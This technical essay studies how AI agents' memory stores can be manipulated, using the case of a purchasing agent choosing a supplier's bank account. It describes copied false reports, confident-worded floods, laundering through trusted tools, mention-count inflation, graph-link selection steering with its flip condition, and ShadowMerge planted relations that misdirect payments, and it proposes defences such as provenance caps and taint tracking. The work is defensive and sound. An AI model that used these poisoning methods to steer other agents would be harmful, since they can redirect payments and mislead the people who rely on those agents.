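Shared mistakes are the main evidence of copying, because accurate sources often agree without copying, but independent sources rarely make the same error. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. By the formulas of Dong and colleagues, copying makes the two sources 1.2 times as likely to share a given correct answer and 40 times as likely to share a given mistake.

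The researchers tested the method on author lists for 1,263 books from 877 online bookstores, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple majority vote was right for 71% of them. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy. Ten of the stores each appeared to have more than ten copiers, but a majority vote among those ten was right only 58% of the time.

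*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method is ineffective when the copied source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to share. Several sources may also copy from one original, or copy through intermediaries. For an agent's memory, a more basic problem is a lack of data. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores had at least ten books in common. The purchasing agent may have saved only one claim each from the trade directory and the reseller, far too few to show a pattern of shared errors.

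### Ten weak records under noisy-OR

Some memory systems combine repeated evidence with a noisy-OR rule. It treats each record as a separate chance of establishing the claim, so the claim fails only if every chance fails:

$$p = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Ten records, each with probability 0.2, give a combined probability of $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$. That would be reasonable if the records were independent and each had a 20% chance of establishing the claim on its own. If all ten are copies of one page, the result should stay at 0.2. The rule also cannot lower a probability, so even a record with a probability just above zero raises the claim's probability.

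Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, use noisy-OR in BeliefMem, which keeps several candidate answers to a question with a probability for each. A language model reads a new observation and estimates the strength $\Delta$ of its support for a conclusion. If keyword matching links the observation to a stored conclusion with probability $p$, the new value is

$$p' = \min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr).$$

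New conclusions start between 0.7 and 0.9. If a conclusion starts at 0.7 and each repetition also has a strength of 0.7, the second mention raises it to 0.91, the third to 0.97 and the fourth to the 0.99 limit. The published procedure attaches references to the supporting evidence but has no step for comparing origins or detecting copies, so four copies of a page count as much as four independent reports.

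A single contradiction has an even larger effect. When an observation supports a different answer, BeliefMem lowers the old answer to 0.25 and adds the new one at 0.7 or more. One web page about account B could therefore lower the registry's account A from 0.99 to 0.25.

Liao and colleagues say that these values are confidence scores for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities. The scores do seem useful for that purpose. The correct conclusion ended up with the highest score for 87.68% of 211 LoCoMo questions, whereas raw evidence counts did not reliably converge on the right answer. The researchers also planted 102 wrong conclusions and then supplied a mix of valid and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of these conclusions as a memory that kept only one answer. Neither test compared copies with independent reports, so the results do not show how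 BeliefMem would handle a false page that many sites reprint.

### Models that read copies as confirmation

Even if the store keeps no score, repetition may sway the language model when it reads the retrieved records. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts from fictional sources. Most models preferred facts from governments and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. Additional training reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

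In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured how exact copies of a report affect whether models accept its claim. They asked four models whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how often they accepted them after reading reports from invented news outlets.

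| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

None of these is a current frontier model, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones. The two small models were also sensitive to the number of outlets. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. An attacker would therefore benefit from publishing the same text on several domains.

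The note about a shared source did not make any model count correctly. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had treated three copies as one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, but it rejected all of them. It apparently treated the note as a warning, since it also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the note.

Removing the copies before the model sees them works better. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues grouped reports that their software recognised as copies and showed the model one report from each group. This lowered the four models' acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points, and for true claims by at most 4.2 points.

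Discarding all but one record can lose information, because a reprint may include a detail that the original left out. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proposes merging the distinct content of a group into one record and limiting the weight of each group. In its experiments, splitting one source's text into four records without changing the words raised the models' support for its answer by 10 to 33 points, so a system that groups too little lets copies dominate. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered support by 9 to 32 points, which means that grouping too much loses real corroboration.

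### Reliability from wording and from channel

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied how repeated reports should change a belief when some of them come from an attacker. Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a supplier's account. When a report with reliability $r$ gives the value $x$, the system updates every candidate $v$ by Bayes' rule, using the likelihood

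$$P(x\mid v)=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } v=x\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-r}{|V|-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of candidate values.

The update made no useful difference on ordinary conversations. Singh replaced it with a rule that keeps the latest value and tested both on 385 LoCoMo questions. The simpler rule scored 72.46 against the update's 69.62 when a language model graded the answers, and 36.27 against 36.77 on word overlap. People in these conversations rarely contradict each other about facts, and the system gave every report the same reliability.

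Singh then had a model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording, with "confirmed" raising the estimate and "I think" lowering it. The estimates averaged 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones. The test had 60 synthetic scenarios of five kinds. In the four kinds where confidence was a good guide to truth, Nous always found the current value. Keeping the latest value worked 67% of the time, choosing the most frequent value 46%, and having a language model read every statement in order 90%. In the fifth kind, the false statements were worded confidently, and Nous was always wrong.

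An attacker can create that fifth situation at will. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the system gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Singh's remedy is the rule

$$r = \min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content}),$$

which works like the trust ceiling in the Trails design, with the channel's level as the ceiling for confident wording.

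To test the rule, Singh simulated attacks with false reports. Four reports from a trusted source established the true value, and the attacker then sent between 1 and 50 false ones through a channel with a provenance level of 0.2. One false report defeated both a memory that kept the latest value and one that judged reliability by wording alone. A majority vote withstood three false reports but not ten. With the minimum rule, no attack succeeded, even with 50 false reports. When Singh removed the limit for the channel, every attack succeeded, so the protection came from the provenance level and not from Bayes' rule.

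With two candidate values and even starting odds, one report at 0.96 can outweigh four others only if each of those scores below about 0.69. In the wording-only condition, the true reports were presumably worded less confidently than the attacker's.

The minimum rule depends on accurate channel labels. When the attacker passed the false value through a trusted tool and the output inherited the tool's trust level, attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Taint propagation brought the rate back to zero, but Singh only simulated it, and assigned the channels' trust levels by hand. An end-to-end test with a small coding assistant reproduced the flooding attack, the laundering through a trusted tool and the taint-propagation fix, again under artificial conditions.

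The rule reduces accuracy when the outsider is right. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. It was 88% with few conflicting reports and 21% with many false ones. The same problem arises when a supplier announces a real change of bank on its website.

### When a report counts against its own claim

Part of that cost comes from the formula. With two candidates, account A and account B, and even starting odds, the log-odds in favour of A are

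$$\sum_{\text{reports of A}}\ln\frac{r}{1-r}\;-\sum_{\text{reports of B}}\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Suppose each trusted report has a reliability of 0.95. One report then contributes $\ln 19\approx 2.94$, and four contribute 11.78. A report of account B at 0.55 contributes 0.20 in the other direction, so 59 of them outweigh the four trusted reports. At 0.51, it takes 295. Singh reports that the defence holds at any volume up to a level of 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. This fits the arithmetic, since 50 reports can outweigh the four trusted ones only if their reliability is at least 0.56. Between 0.5 and 0.56, an attacker can still succeed by adding more pages.

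The logarithm is negative for trust below 0.5. A report at 0.2 contributes $-1.39$, so a web page at that level that names account B makes account A look more likely. Low-trust reports therefore move the belief away from the value they support, although Singh describes them as unable to move it. This helped the defence in the flood test, because each false report strengthened the true value, but it also means that each honest report of a true correction at 0.3 pushes the system further from the truth.

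An attacker could exploit this by publishing true information. If nine web pages rated 0.2 correctly give account A, they contribute $-12.5$, which outweighs the four trusted reports, and the system switches to account B.

A report has no effect when $r = 1/|V|$, so the neutral point is one half for two candidates and one sixth for six. Nous adds a candidate whenever a new value appears, so an attacker can lower the neutral point by inventing more account numbers. With six candidates, a report with $r = 0.2$ counts in favour of its own claim, and a flood of such reports can work again.

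Dong and colleagues use the same threshold in their model, counting a source as good only if its accuracy exceeds $1/(1+n)$. The threshold makes sense there because $A$ estimates how often the source is right, and a source that is wrong more often than chance is evidence against what it says. A provenance level of 0.2, like the tier values in Karunanidhi's system, is not a measured rate of accuracy.

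A better design would make distrust neutral. The system could multiply the log of each report's likelihood ratio by a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means "ignore this report". A page from a distrusted channel would then have little or no effect, in either direction. But if the weight is above zero, a large enough flood still wins, so the system also needs a limit on the total from each origin $g$:

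$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \log(\text{odds before}) + \sum_{g}\min\Bigl(c_g,\ \sum_{i\in g} w_i\log LR_i\Bigr).$$

This limit applies to reports that support the claim, and opposing reports need a matching lower limit. Liu and colleagues use the same idea to limit each group's weight. With $c_g$ set to the value of one report, fifty copies from one site count as one report.

But an attacker can register fifty sites, so it is safer to put one limit on all the material that outsiders can write. If the combined likelihood ratio of the whole open web were capped at 4, no number of pages could raise the credence in account B from 20% to more than 50%. The supplier's honest announcement would still raise that credence enough to justify a phone call. The drawback is that many independent outside reports, if the company ever had them, would also have a combined likelihood ratio of at most 4.

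### Counting mentions

Some systems count repetitions to decide which facts the agent reads. Graphiti, Zep's open-source graph memory, has an option to rank a pool of facts matching the query by how many episodes mention them and keep the top ten. If someone submits an exact copy of a stored fact, Graphiti merges the copy with the original and adds one to the original's count.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, showed that repeating true facts is enough to make an agent answer wrongly, even if nobody adds a false one. They used nine long conversations between two people. One speaker's agent answered questions from a shared memory, while the other speaker resubmitted facts the first had already stated. These facts were true to the conversation but did not answer the question. Resubmitting them raised their counts, which pushed the one that did out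 of the top ten.

The researchers tested the 162 of 430 questions for which ten resubmissions were enough, and the attacker needed a median of five. The correct fact dropped out of the top ten on 83% of these questions, compared with 3% when the attacker resubmitted the same number of facts from outside the pool. The agent had originally answered 66 of the questions correctly. The attack made 70% of those answers wrong, compared with 2% for harmless writes. With a different model reading the facts, the attack made 72% of 67 answers wrong. The 70% rate should not be generalized to all questions, because the researchers chose ones that were open to the attack.

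Checking the origin of each fact would not reveal the attack, because the first speaker had supplied all the resubmitted facts. The flaw is that mentions are counted without checking who made them. Fei and colleagues changed the count so that, for each reader, it includes only mentions from the reader's own side or from the fact's original writer. After this change, the attack caused only one of the 66 answers to be wrong, and performance without an attack did not suffer. A writer can still promote its own facts by repeating them, but a provenance check can trace those facts to the writer because they carry its name.

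In the purchasing agent's case, an outsider could therefore push the registry record far down the ranking without mentioning account B. Resubmitting ten accurate facts about the supplier's delivery times and opening hours might do this, if the facts match the query well enough to enter the pool.

### An agent that repeats itself

The most common copier of claims in an agent's memory may be the agent itself. Suppose an employee asks where the supplier banks. The agent retrieves the web note and answers "account B". At the end of the session, the system extracts a new record from the conversation. The store now has two records of the same claim, with different dates, wording and writers.

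The second record adds no evidence, because the agent took its answer from the note. A system that counts the record anyway will add another apparent confirmation each time somebody asks. Under noisy-OR, ten such conversations at 0.2 each would give a claim from one web page a credence of 0.89. Stores can then fill up with false records that agree with one another, as they did in Chen, Chen and colleagues' experiments.

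The system can avoid this by using the list of parent items it saves when it writes a record. For each record, it can follow the parents back to the original sources and collect those whose own text states the claim. The support for account B is then the number of separate sources collected, however many records there are. A restatement leads back to the same web page, so it doesn't raise the count. If the agent queries the registry while answering, the registry's reply is a new source. The source must itself state the claim because a summary might draw on both the registry and the web page, and the registry should not count as support for account B.

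Like taint propagation, this works only if the parent list is complete. If the list is missing, the system should assume the agent's statement has no independent support.

Liao and colleagues describe a subtler version that they call self-reinforcing error. A service times out a few times because of a temporary limit, and the agent stores "API X failed". It then avoids the service, so it never sees it working. Later records may all mark the service as unusable, although none of them results from a new attempt. Tracing a record's parents helps only if the system recognises that the record comes from the earlier conclusion. BeliefMem keeps "temporary limit" as an alternative explanation, which gives the agent a reason to try again.

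### How hard it is to establish independence

Copying is common outside the agent as well. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is higher, since many near-copies were not in their sample.

Their software, which compares short runs of words, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. A second test checks how many of the names, numbers and other specific details in a report are missing from an earlier one. It detected 91% of the rewrites by phi4, and 74% when the model had also added invented details. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it detected just 17% of the cases in which journalists had based separate articles on the same source, because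 journalists usually add their own details.

These errors matter a lot if the system only counts sources. With ten copies and a 92% chance of detecting each, the chance of missing at least one is $1-0.92^{10}\approx 57\%$, and the missed copy looks like a second source. In the simulated stream, a rule that accepted a claim after two apparently separate sources let in 57% of the copied lies and all of the reworded ones. It also rejected every true claim that had only one source. Removing detected copies and then asking a model to judge was more robust. In a test with real articles, this method reduced phi4's acceptance of lies from 57–67% to 9% for exact copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details.

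Better text comparison will not fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the grouping from text if the same text could have arisen in two different ways. Two short pages with the same text, "payments now go to account B", may come from two people who each called the supplier, or from one person with two websites.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on the claim. Two newspapers may have separate reporters covering the supplier's move to a new warehouse, yet take the new account number from the same press release. They then count as two sources for the move but only one for the account number. Sources that don't copy from each other may still not be independent, because two parties can agree on a lie and each write it up separately. Metales and colleagues found no defence against such collusion.

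A memory system should treat records as dependent unless the way the information arrived gives it reason to think otherwise, especially when a mistake would be serious. Different wording, domains or dates are not enough, because one attacker can supply all of them. Louck's requirement that two independent trusted sources agree before a payment also depends on distinguishing sources that are independent from those that only appear to be.

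The purchasing agent's five records of account B should count as one source until someone finds out where each publisher got the account number. Calling the supplier would add a second source if the phone number was already in the company's files, but not if it came from the page.

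## How graph links decide which memories are read

In a graph store, the purchasing agent's five records of account B all link to the supplier's node, and so does the registry record of account A. The model reads only a few of the records around that node, and in many graph memories the links help determine which ones. Links are useful for finding related facts, but anyone who can add them can also influence what the agent reads.

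### Joining facts from several records

Links help most when no single record answers the question. Suppose an invoice shows only a trading name. One stored record identifies the company that uses that name, and the registry lists the company's account under its legal name. A similarity search for the trading name may miss the registry record because the trading name doesn't appear in it. A search that follows links can go from the trading name to the company and then to its registry record.

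*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) presents HippoRAG 2, a system built for questions of this kind. A language model breaks each passage into triples such as "Erik Hort, born in, Montebello". The names and phrases become nodes, and each passage also becomes a node, linked to the phrases it contains. One test question was which county Erik Hort's birthplace is part of. The best embedding model found the passage about Hort, but its next results were about Horton Park and Hertfordshire, which only have similar names. HippoRAG 2 also returned the passage about Montebello, which the agent needs to find the county.

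On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several passages, HippoRAG 2 retrieved 74.7% of the necessary passages in its top five results, compared with 69.7% for the embedding model. On 2Wiki, a similar set, the figures were 90.4% and 76.5%. The gain was smaller for questions about a single fact, at 2.6 points on one set and 0.7 on another.

Much of the benefit depends on where the search starts. HippoRAG 2 compares the whole question with the stored triples and starts from the phrases in the best matches. Starting from the names in the question instead lowered the MuSiQue figure to 53.8%, well below the embedding model's, although the 2Wiki figure stayed high.

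### Personalized PageRank and clusters

A node's degree is the number of its links, and its strength is the total weight of those links. A hub has far more links than most nodes. Centrality is the general name for measures of how well connected a node is.

HippoRAG 2 ranks passages by Personalized PageRank, a version of the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains it as a random walk that follows links and regularly restarts from a chosen node. A node's score is the long-run probability that the walk is there. The query determines the starting nodes, called seeds. As *HippoRAG* (2024) points out, the algorithm spreads probability only from these seeds, so the same node can score high for one question and low for another.

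The scores $\pi$ satisfy

$$\pi = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)P^{\top}\pi.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a restart at each step, and $r$ gives the share of restarts that each seed receives. The matrix $P$ gives the chance of moving from one node to another, which is the weight of the link between them divided by the strength of the node the walk is leaving. The scores add up to 1.

Suppose the supplier's node is the only seed and $\alpha$ is one half. The registry record, the web note about account B and two notes about deliveries each link only to that node. The supplier's node then scores 0.667 and each record scores 0.083. The registry record and the web note score the same because their links are the same. If someone adds six more records that link only to the supplier's node, all ten records score 0.033. The walk's total probability is fixed, so adding links reduces the share that reaches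 each existing record.

Other memory systems first use community clustering, which divides the graph into communities of nodes with many links inside each community and few between them. Microsoft's GraphRAG does this with the Leiden algorithm and answers broad questions from a summary of each community. Leiden looks for a division with high modularity, which is the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected if links were placed at random and each node kept the same total link weight. The agent then reads different things about the supplier depending on which community the supplier's node belongs to.

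### From joint retrieval to lasting knowledge

HippoRAG 2's links mostly reflect what the passages mention. In Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), *HeLa-Mem*, links also grow through use. The design borrows from Hebbian learning, the idea that brain cells which are active together form stronger connections. Each conversation turn is a node, and consecutive turns start with a weak link. After a retrieval, the system updates the link between items $i$ and $j$:

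$$w_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,w_{ij} + \eta\, I_{ij},$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent retrieved both items together and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. An item becomes a hub when the total weight of its links passes a threshold:

$$D(i) = \sum_j w_{ij} > \delta_{\text{hub}}.$$

A language model then reads the hub and its strongly connected neighbours and condenses them into entries for a separate, long-term store, including facts and the user's stable characteristics. Zhu and colleagues call this step Hebbian distillation. The agent searches both the long-term store and the original turns, so joint retrieval can eventually turn a remark into established knowledge. The system also removes items that have weak links, have long been inactive and have not been accessed recently. A registry record that the agent needs twice a year might meet all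 three conditions.

Links also change the ranking of ordinary turns. Each item first gets a base score $S_0$ from its similarity to the query, its keywords and its age. It then receives part of its neighbours' scores:

$$S(j) = S_0(j) + \beta\sum_i S_0(i)\,w_{ij}.$$

The agent reads the ten turns with the highest base scores and a few others that this second score brings up.

On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, removing the spread of scores along graph links lowered F1 on questions that need several facts from 36.0 to 33.9. Removing hub detection and distillation lowered it to 30.2. On the other three question types, F1 fell by 1.7 to 1.9 points without spreading and by 4.0 to 5.0 points without hub detection and distillation. Hub detection and distillation therefore contributed more than spreading, but removing them took away the whole long-term store, so the test doesn't show that hubs are a better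 source of lasting knowledge than other items. The averages printed alongside these F1 scores do not match them.

A second benchmark, LongMemEval-S, shows more clearly when links help. On questions that draw on several sessions, HeLa-Mem answered 57.1% correctly, compared with 48.5% for plain retrieval. On questions about a single session, it did worse than plain retrieval, with 78.9% correct compared with 85.9%.

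The published decay rate does not fit the update formula. With the values Zhu and colleagues give, $\lambda = 0.995$ and $\eta = 0.02$, a link would lose 99.5% of its weight at every update, and joint retrieval could never raise it above about 0.02. Yet their case study includes a link of weight 0.52 between a memory of career advice and a memory of the conference where the user met the adviser. Most likely, a link keeps 99.5% of its weight, which makes $\lambda$ 0.005 and the highest possible weight 4. About 28 joint retrievals in a row would then take a link from zero to 0.52. ReinerBRO's code repository, *HeLa-Mem*, covers the LongMemEval experiments but does not yet include the LoCoMo code behind the case study, which it promises for later.

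Zhu and colleagues did not test attacks, so the security consequences are also an inference. When the agent retrieves ten items, the update strengthens all 45 links between them, regardless of who wrote the items or whether they are true. If $\lambda$ is 0.005, fifty joint retrievals in a row would raise a new link to 0.89. A note about account B that was retrieved with the same nine items every time would then have a total link weight of about 8, which might make it a hub. The language model could then record "supplier uses account B" as a fact. HeLa-Mem keeps links from each distilled entry to its source turns, so a developer could use those links to carry the "untrusted" label over to the entry.

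*Validation-Gated Hebbian Learning for Adaptive Agent Memory* (2025) describes a system called Kairos, which has a stricter rule. When a reasoning module uses links as a source, Kairos strengthens them only if the module's output passes validation. This helps only if the validator does not share the agent's errors.

### Steering what another agent reads

Repeating true facts can push the right answer out of a ranking based on mention counts. Fei and colleagues found that adding links can also displace the right answer in other graph memories. In their example, an agent must transfer money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shares the memory adds six links, which move an unrelated passage about someone called Chris Evans to the top of the selection, and the first agent pays the wrong author.

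The passage comes from a trusted source and the attacker has not altered it, so checking who wrote each selected record reveals nothing wrong. Tracing the records' parents doesn't help either, because none of the selected records derives from anything the attacker wrote. The links affect the ranking, but the model doesn't see them because it reads only records. Fei and colleagues call this selection steering.

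In the purchasing case, an attacker might use links to raise the retrieval rank of the registry record for a different company with a similar name. The agent would then read a genuine, trusted account number that belongs to the wrong company.

The attacker needs permission to write to the memory and must know or guess which entities the victim's query will match. Both requirements are easy to meet in a shared memory. Zep and Graphiti accept a new relation between two entities directly, and every system in the study also extracts links from the text it accepts.

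### The flip condition

Whether a new link changes the selection depends on how much probability it can divert. Suppose an attacker adds a link of weight $W$ from a seed $s$ to a record $w$. When the walk follows a link out of $s$, it now takes the new one with probability $W/(W+\text{str}(s))$, where $\text{str}(s)$ was the seed's strength before the attack. Adding this up over all the seeds gives the approximate gain in the record's score:

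$$\kappa(W) = (1-\alpha)\sum_s \pi(s)\,\frac{W}{W+\text{str}(s)}.$$

Fei and colleagues call this gain the capture. It comes at the expense of the seeds' existing neighbours, and their loss is the drain.

The memory passes the $k$ highest-scoring records to the model. If $m_k$ is the lowest score among them, the attacker's chosen record enters the selection when

$$\kappa(W) > m_k - \pi(w).$$

The right-hand side is the gap the outside record has to close. Both sides are computed from the graph before the attack, so an operator can work out in advance which queries are exposed. This short form leaves out what the weakest selected record loses. The full version divides the outside record's gain by its remaining gap to get a ratio $x$, and predicts a change when $x$ exceeds 1.

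In one HotpotQA question, the query matched five seeds. Four had a strength of 3 and a score of about 0.001 each, and the fifth was a hub with a strength of 20 and a score of 0.012. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and one link of weight 1 from each seed to the wrong record, the capture is

$$\tfrac12\left(4\times\frac{0.001}{1+3}+\frac{0.012}{1+20}\right)\approx 0.00079.$$

The gap was 0.00076, and the capture was just large enough, with $x = 1.03$. The wrong record entered the selection in fifth place, but the correct record stayed in first, so a change in the selection does not necessarily change the answer.

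The hub had three quarters of the seeds' total score but supplied only about a third of the capture, because walks leaving it were split between the new link and its existing links. Heavier links would increase the capture, but by the same formula it could not exceed about 0.008 in this example, even if every walk leaving a seed took the attacker's link.

The researchers built a graph from 1,000 other HotpotQA questions, tested the condition on 732 of them, and recorded their predictions before attacking the graph. With links of weight 1, they predicted that 34.2% of the selections would change, and 35.5% did. With links of weight 120, they predicted 91.0%, and 94.4% changed. The predictions were slightly low because the formula ignores probability that returns to the target record by longer routes. The ratio $x$ also ranked the queries almost perfectly. When a query whose selection changed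 was paired with one whose selection didn't, the first had the higher ratio 99% of the time (AUC 0.99).

### Attacks through ordinary text and clusters

An attacker who can only submit text can still create links. In another test, the attacker added one short passage for each seed entity, connecting that entity to one in the first record outside the top five. HippoRAG 2 then extracted the links from these passages. On 36.5% of 200 questions, the passages changed which records were selected without being selected themselves. Passages of the same form about unrelated entities never changed the selection. An outsider publishing web pages would probably succeed less often, since this attacker could read the shared graph and knew which record ranked sixth.

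An attacker can also push the correct record out of the top results by adding links to an entity in that record. In a memory of two-person conversations, the correct record was among the top five for about 59% of questions, but for only 48% after the attacker linked the seeds to such an entity. The links shifted some probability away from records next to the seeds and spread it over every record attached to that entity. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the answer, only what the victim is likely to ask about.

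Clusters have a similar threshold. Suppose an attacker adds links of weight 1 between two communities. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the communities' strengths after the attack, $e$ the weight of the links between them and $M$ the total link weight in the graph. Merging the two then changes modularity by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{e}{M} - \frac{K_1 K_2}{2M^2}.$$

For example, suppose two communities have strengths of 10 and 20 and no links between them, in a graph with a total weight of 50. Each new link between them adds 1 to the weight connecting them, to each community's strength and to the graph's total weight. After two links, merging the communities would change modularity by $\Delta Q = -0.010$. After a third, $\Delta Q$ rises to 0.003, so merging them improves the division. A related formula gives the number of links needed to move a single node.

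In the graphs that Fei and colleagues tested, the median threshold for moving an entity to another community was at most two links. In one recorded conversation, a speaker's casual remark connecting a Prius with a cabin moved the Prius from a community of 60 entities to a community of three. A question about the other speaker's car then retrieved the wrong summary. Across the test, one such remark moved a quarter of the target entities, and three moved half.

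With six added links, the share of questions for which the agent saw the right community fell from 84.5% to 51.3%, but accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The researchers found more harm where the model reads the selected records themselves.

### Which selectors are exposed

Storing links does not by itself make a graph memory open to steering. Fei and colleagues classified ten selectors in five systems by examining their code. They counted a selector as exposed if links, or a limit on the number of candidates, can determine which records are considered at all, or if the link-based part of the score can keep growing as someone adds more links.

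| System | Selector | Class | Result of adding links or mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Personalized PageRank | Exposed | Selections changed as the flip condition predicts |
| HippoRAG 2 | Embedding search, used when no seed matches | Closed | No change |
| Graphiti | Distance from the user's node | Closed | No change in 430 selections |
| Graphiti | Combined embedding and keyword ranks | Closed | No change in 135 selections |
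| Graphiti | Number of mentions | Exposed | Correct fact often left the top ten |
| Mem0 | Embedding search | Closed | No change |
| Mem0 | Graph relations | Exposed | Correct fact left the candidate pool in 50% of cases when the pool was full |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | Community summaries | Exposed | Entities changed community at the predicted threshold |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | Number of relationships citing a text | Exposed | One added relationship brought in a wrong text on 63% of queries |
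| LightRAG | Texts found through matching entities | Closed | No change in 36 selections |

Graphiti's distance ranking shows how a selector can use links safely. It starts with a pool of facts chosen by their content, then favours those one step from the user's node. For 392 of the 430 questions, every fact in the pool was one step away, so more links could not improve any fact's position. In general, if content alone determines the pool and links can add at most $g_{\max}$ to a record's score, links can change the selection only when the last record included and the first one left out differ in score by at most $g_{\max}$ before links are counted.

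"Closed" refers only to steering retrieval through links. An attacker can still plant a false record whose wording matches the query, and an embedding search may then select it.

### How often steering misdirects a payment

Changing which records are selected often does no damage, because the model still receives the right record or doesn't use the wrong one. Fei and colleagues gave an agent a tool that recorded transfers in a simulated ledger, then asked it questions whose answers determined the recipient. On a HotpotQA graph with 37,066 nodes, steering misdirected 22 (4.4%) of the 499 transfers that the agent had made correctly before the attack. In a memory shared with a compromised agent, it misdirected 14 of 132 (10.6%). Checking each record's origin blocked none of the misdirected transfers on the larger graph.

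A separate test on the conversation memory used only questions the model had answered correctly before the attack. Below the flip threshold, none of 316 attempts produced a harmful answer, although 18% changed the selection. Above it, 8.1% of 1,372 attempts produced one. The records were read by Qwen2.5-72B, which is well behind current models. A stronger model might notice that a passage about the wrong person does not answer the question, but if the correct record never reached it, it could recover only by searching again.

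These rates are far below the proportion of selections an attacker can change, but a company that makes thousands of payments could not accept them. Such a failure would also be hard to investigate, because every record in the agent's context would be genuine.

### When the model reads the planted relation

*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) takes a more direct approach. Its attacker tries to get the model to read planted material by using the graph's structure to put it next to the true fact.

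A relation in these memories has an entity, a type and a value, as in "supplier, receives payments at, account A". The attacker sends one ordinary message from a regular user account, worded so that the system extracts "supplier, receives payments at, account B". Both relations have the same entity and type, so a later question about the supplier's payments retrieves both. The language model then has to choose between them, because the memory stored the conflict without resolving it.

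The system may fail to extract a relation from a false sentence, may attach the relation to another entity, or may rank it too low to be read. The attacker therefore chooses an entity that future questions are likely to mention, gives the false relation the same type as the true one, and searches for wording that the system is likely to extract correctly and retrieve.

In tests on Mem0 with medical questions, shopping tasks and simulated tool use, an average of 93.8% of the targeted questions ended with the attacker's answer. The best of three older attacks, adapted to the same setting, reached 43.5%, and simply stating the false claim reached 28.9%. Performance on unrelated tasks was 97.3%, compared with 98.4% without an attack, so an operator watching overall accuracy would probably not notice. When the planted relation had a rank in the model's context, it came first 91.6% of the time.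 In a smaller test on Graphiti, with tool-use tasks only, the attack succeeded 80% of the time.

Rewriting each message before storage did not help. On a smaller sample, the average success rate was 91.3% both with and without rewriting, because the rewritten messages kept the same entity, relation type and value.

The test conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. Each memory held only 20 to 40 background interactions and one honest interaction about the targeted entity, and the agent read relations from the graph without the original texts. The setting also did not include a company registry with its own trust level. Still, the agent's main model was GPT-5.5, and two other recent models resisted the planted relation no better, so the weakness is not limited to small models.

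ShadowMerge leaves evidence that selection steering does not, because the planted relation appears in the model's context. A system that records who wrote each relation can therefore detect that an ordinary user entered the supplier's new bank details. Luo and colleagues suggest checking each relation's origin and whether its writer has authority over that type of fact, but they did not test these checks. An origin check that stops ShadowMerge would still miss the six links in the transfer example.

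### What a central position is evidence of

A record's centrality measures how easily the search reaches it from the query through the stored links. Centrality can be a good guide to relevance when an answer combines several records and the search starts from the right entities. It is less useful for a question that one record can answer, as the single-session results for HeLa-Mem suggest.

Centrality is weak evidence of truth because a link means only that a record mentions the supplier or that two items suited the same queries, not that one item endorses another. In the example with four records, the registry record and the web note had the same PageRank score, and no computation on those links could have shown which account was true.

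On the web, a link to a page is at least sometimes a recommendation. Spammers exploited this by building link farms, groups of pages that link to one another to raise a page's rank. But spammers controlled only the outgoing links of their own pages, so a farm could redistribute only the score its pages received. Fei and colleagues point out that a graph memory lacks this restriction. Any writer may be able to attach a link to the supplier's node. Because a query about the supplier starts at that node, the link would divert part of the score immediately.

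Links could be evidence of truth if each one recorded an independent check. Suppose three people in accounts had each called the supplier and linked their confirmation to the registry record. The record would then be well connected and well supported, but the support would come from the calls. The system should count those calls directly, because a centrality score would mix them with every link created by a web page.

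The agent can therefore use the supplier's links to find the registry record, the delivery notes and the conflicting claims about account B. A dozen more pages linking account B to the supplier should not change account B's credence or its authority over payments. If the registry record is missing from the top five results, the agent should not treat that as a sign that the company has no account on file.

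## Limiting what one writer's links can change

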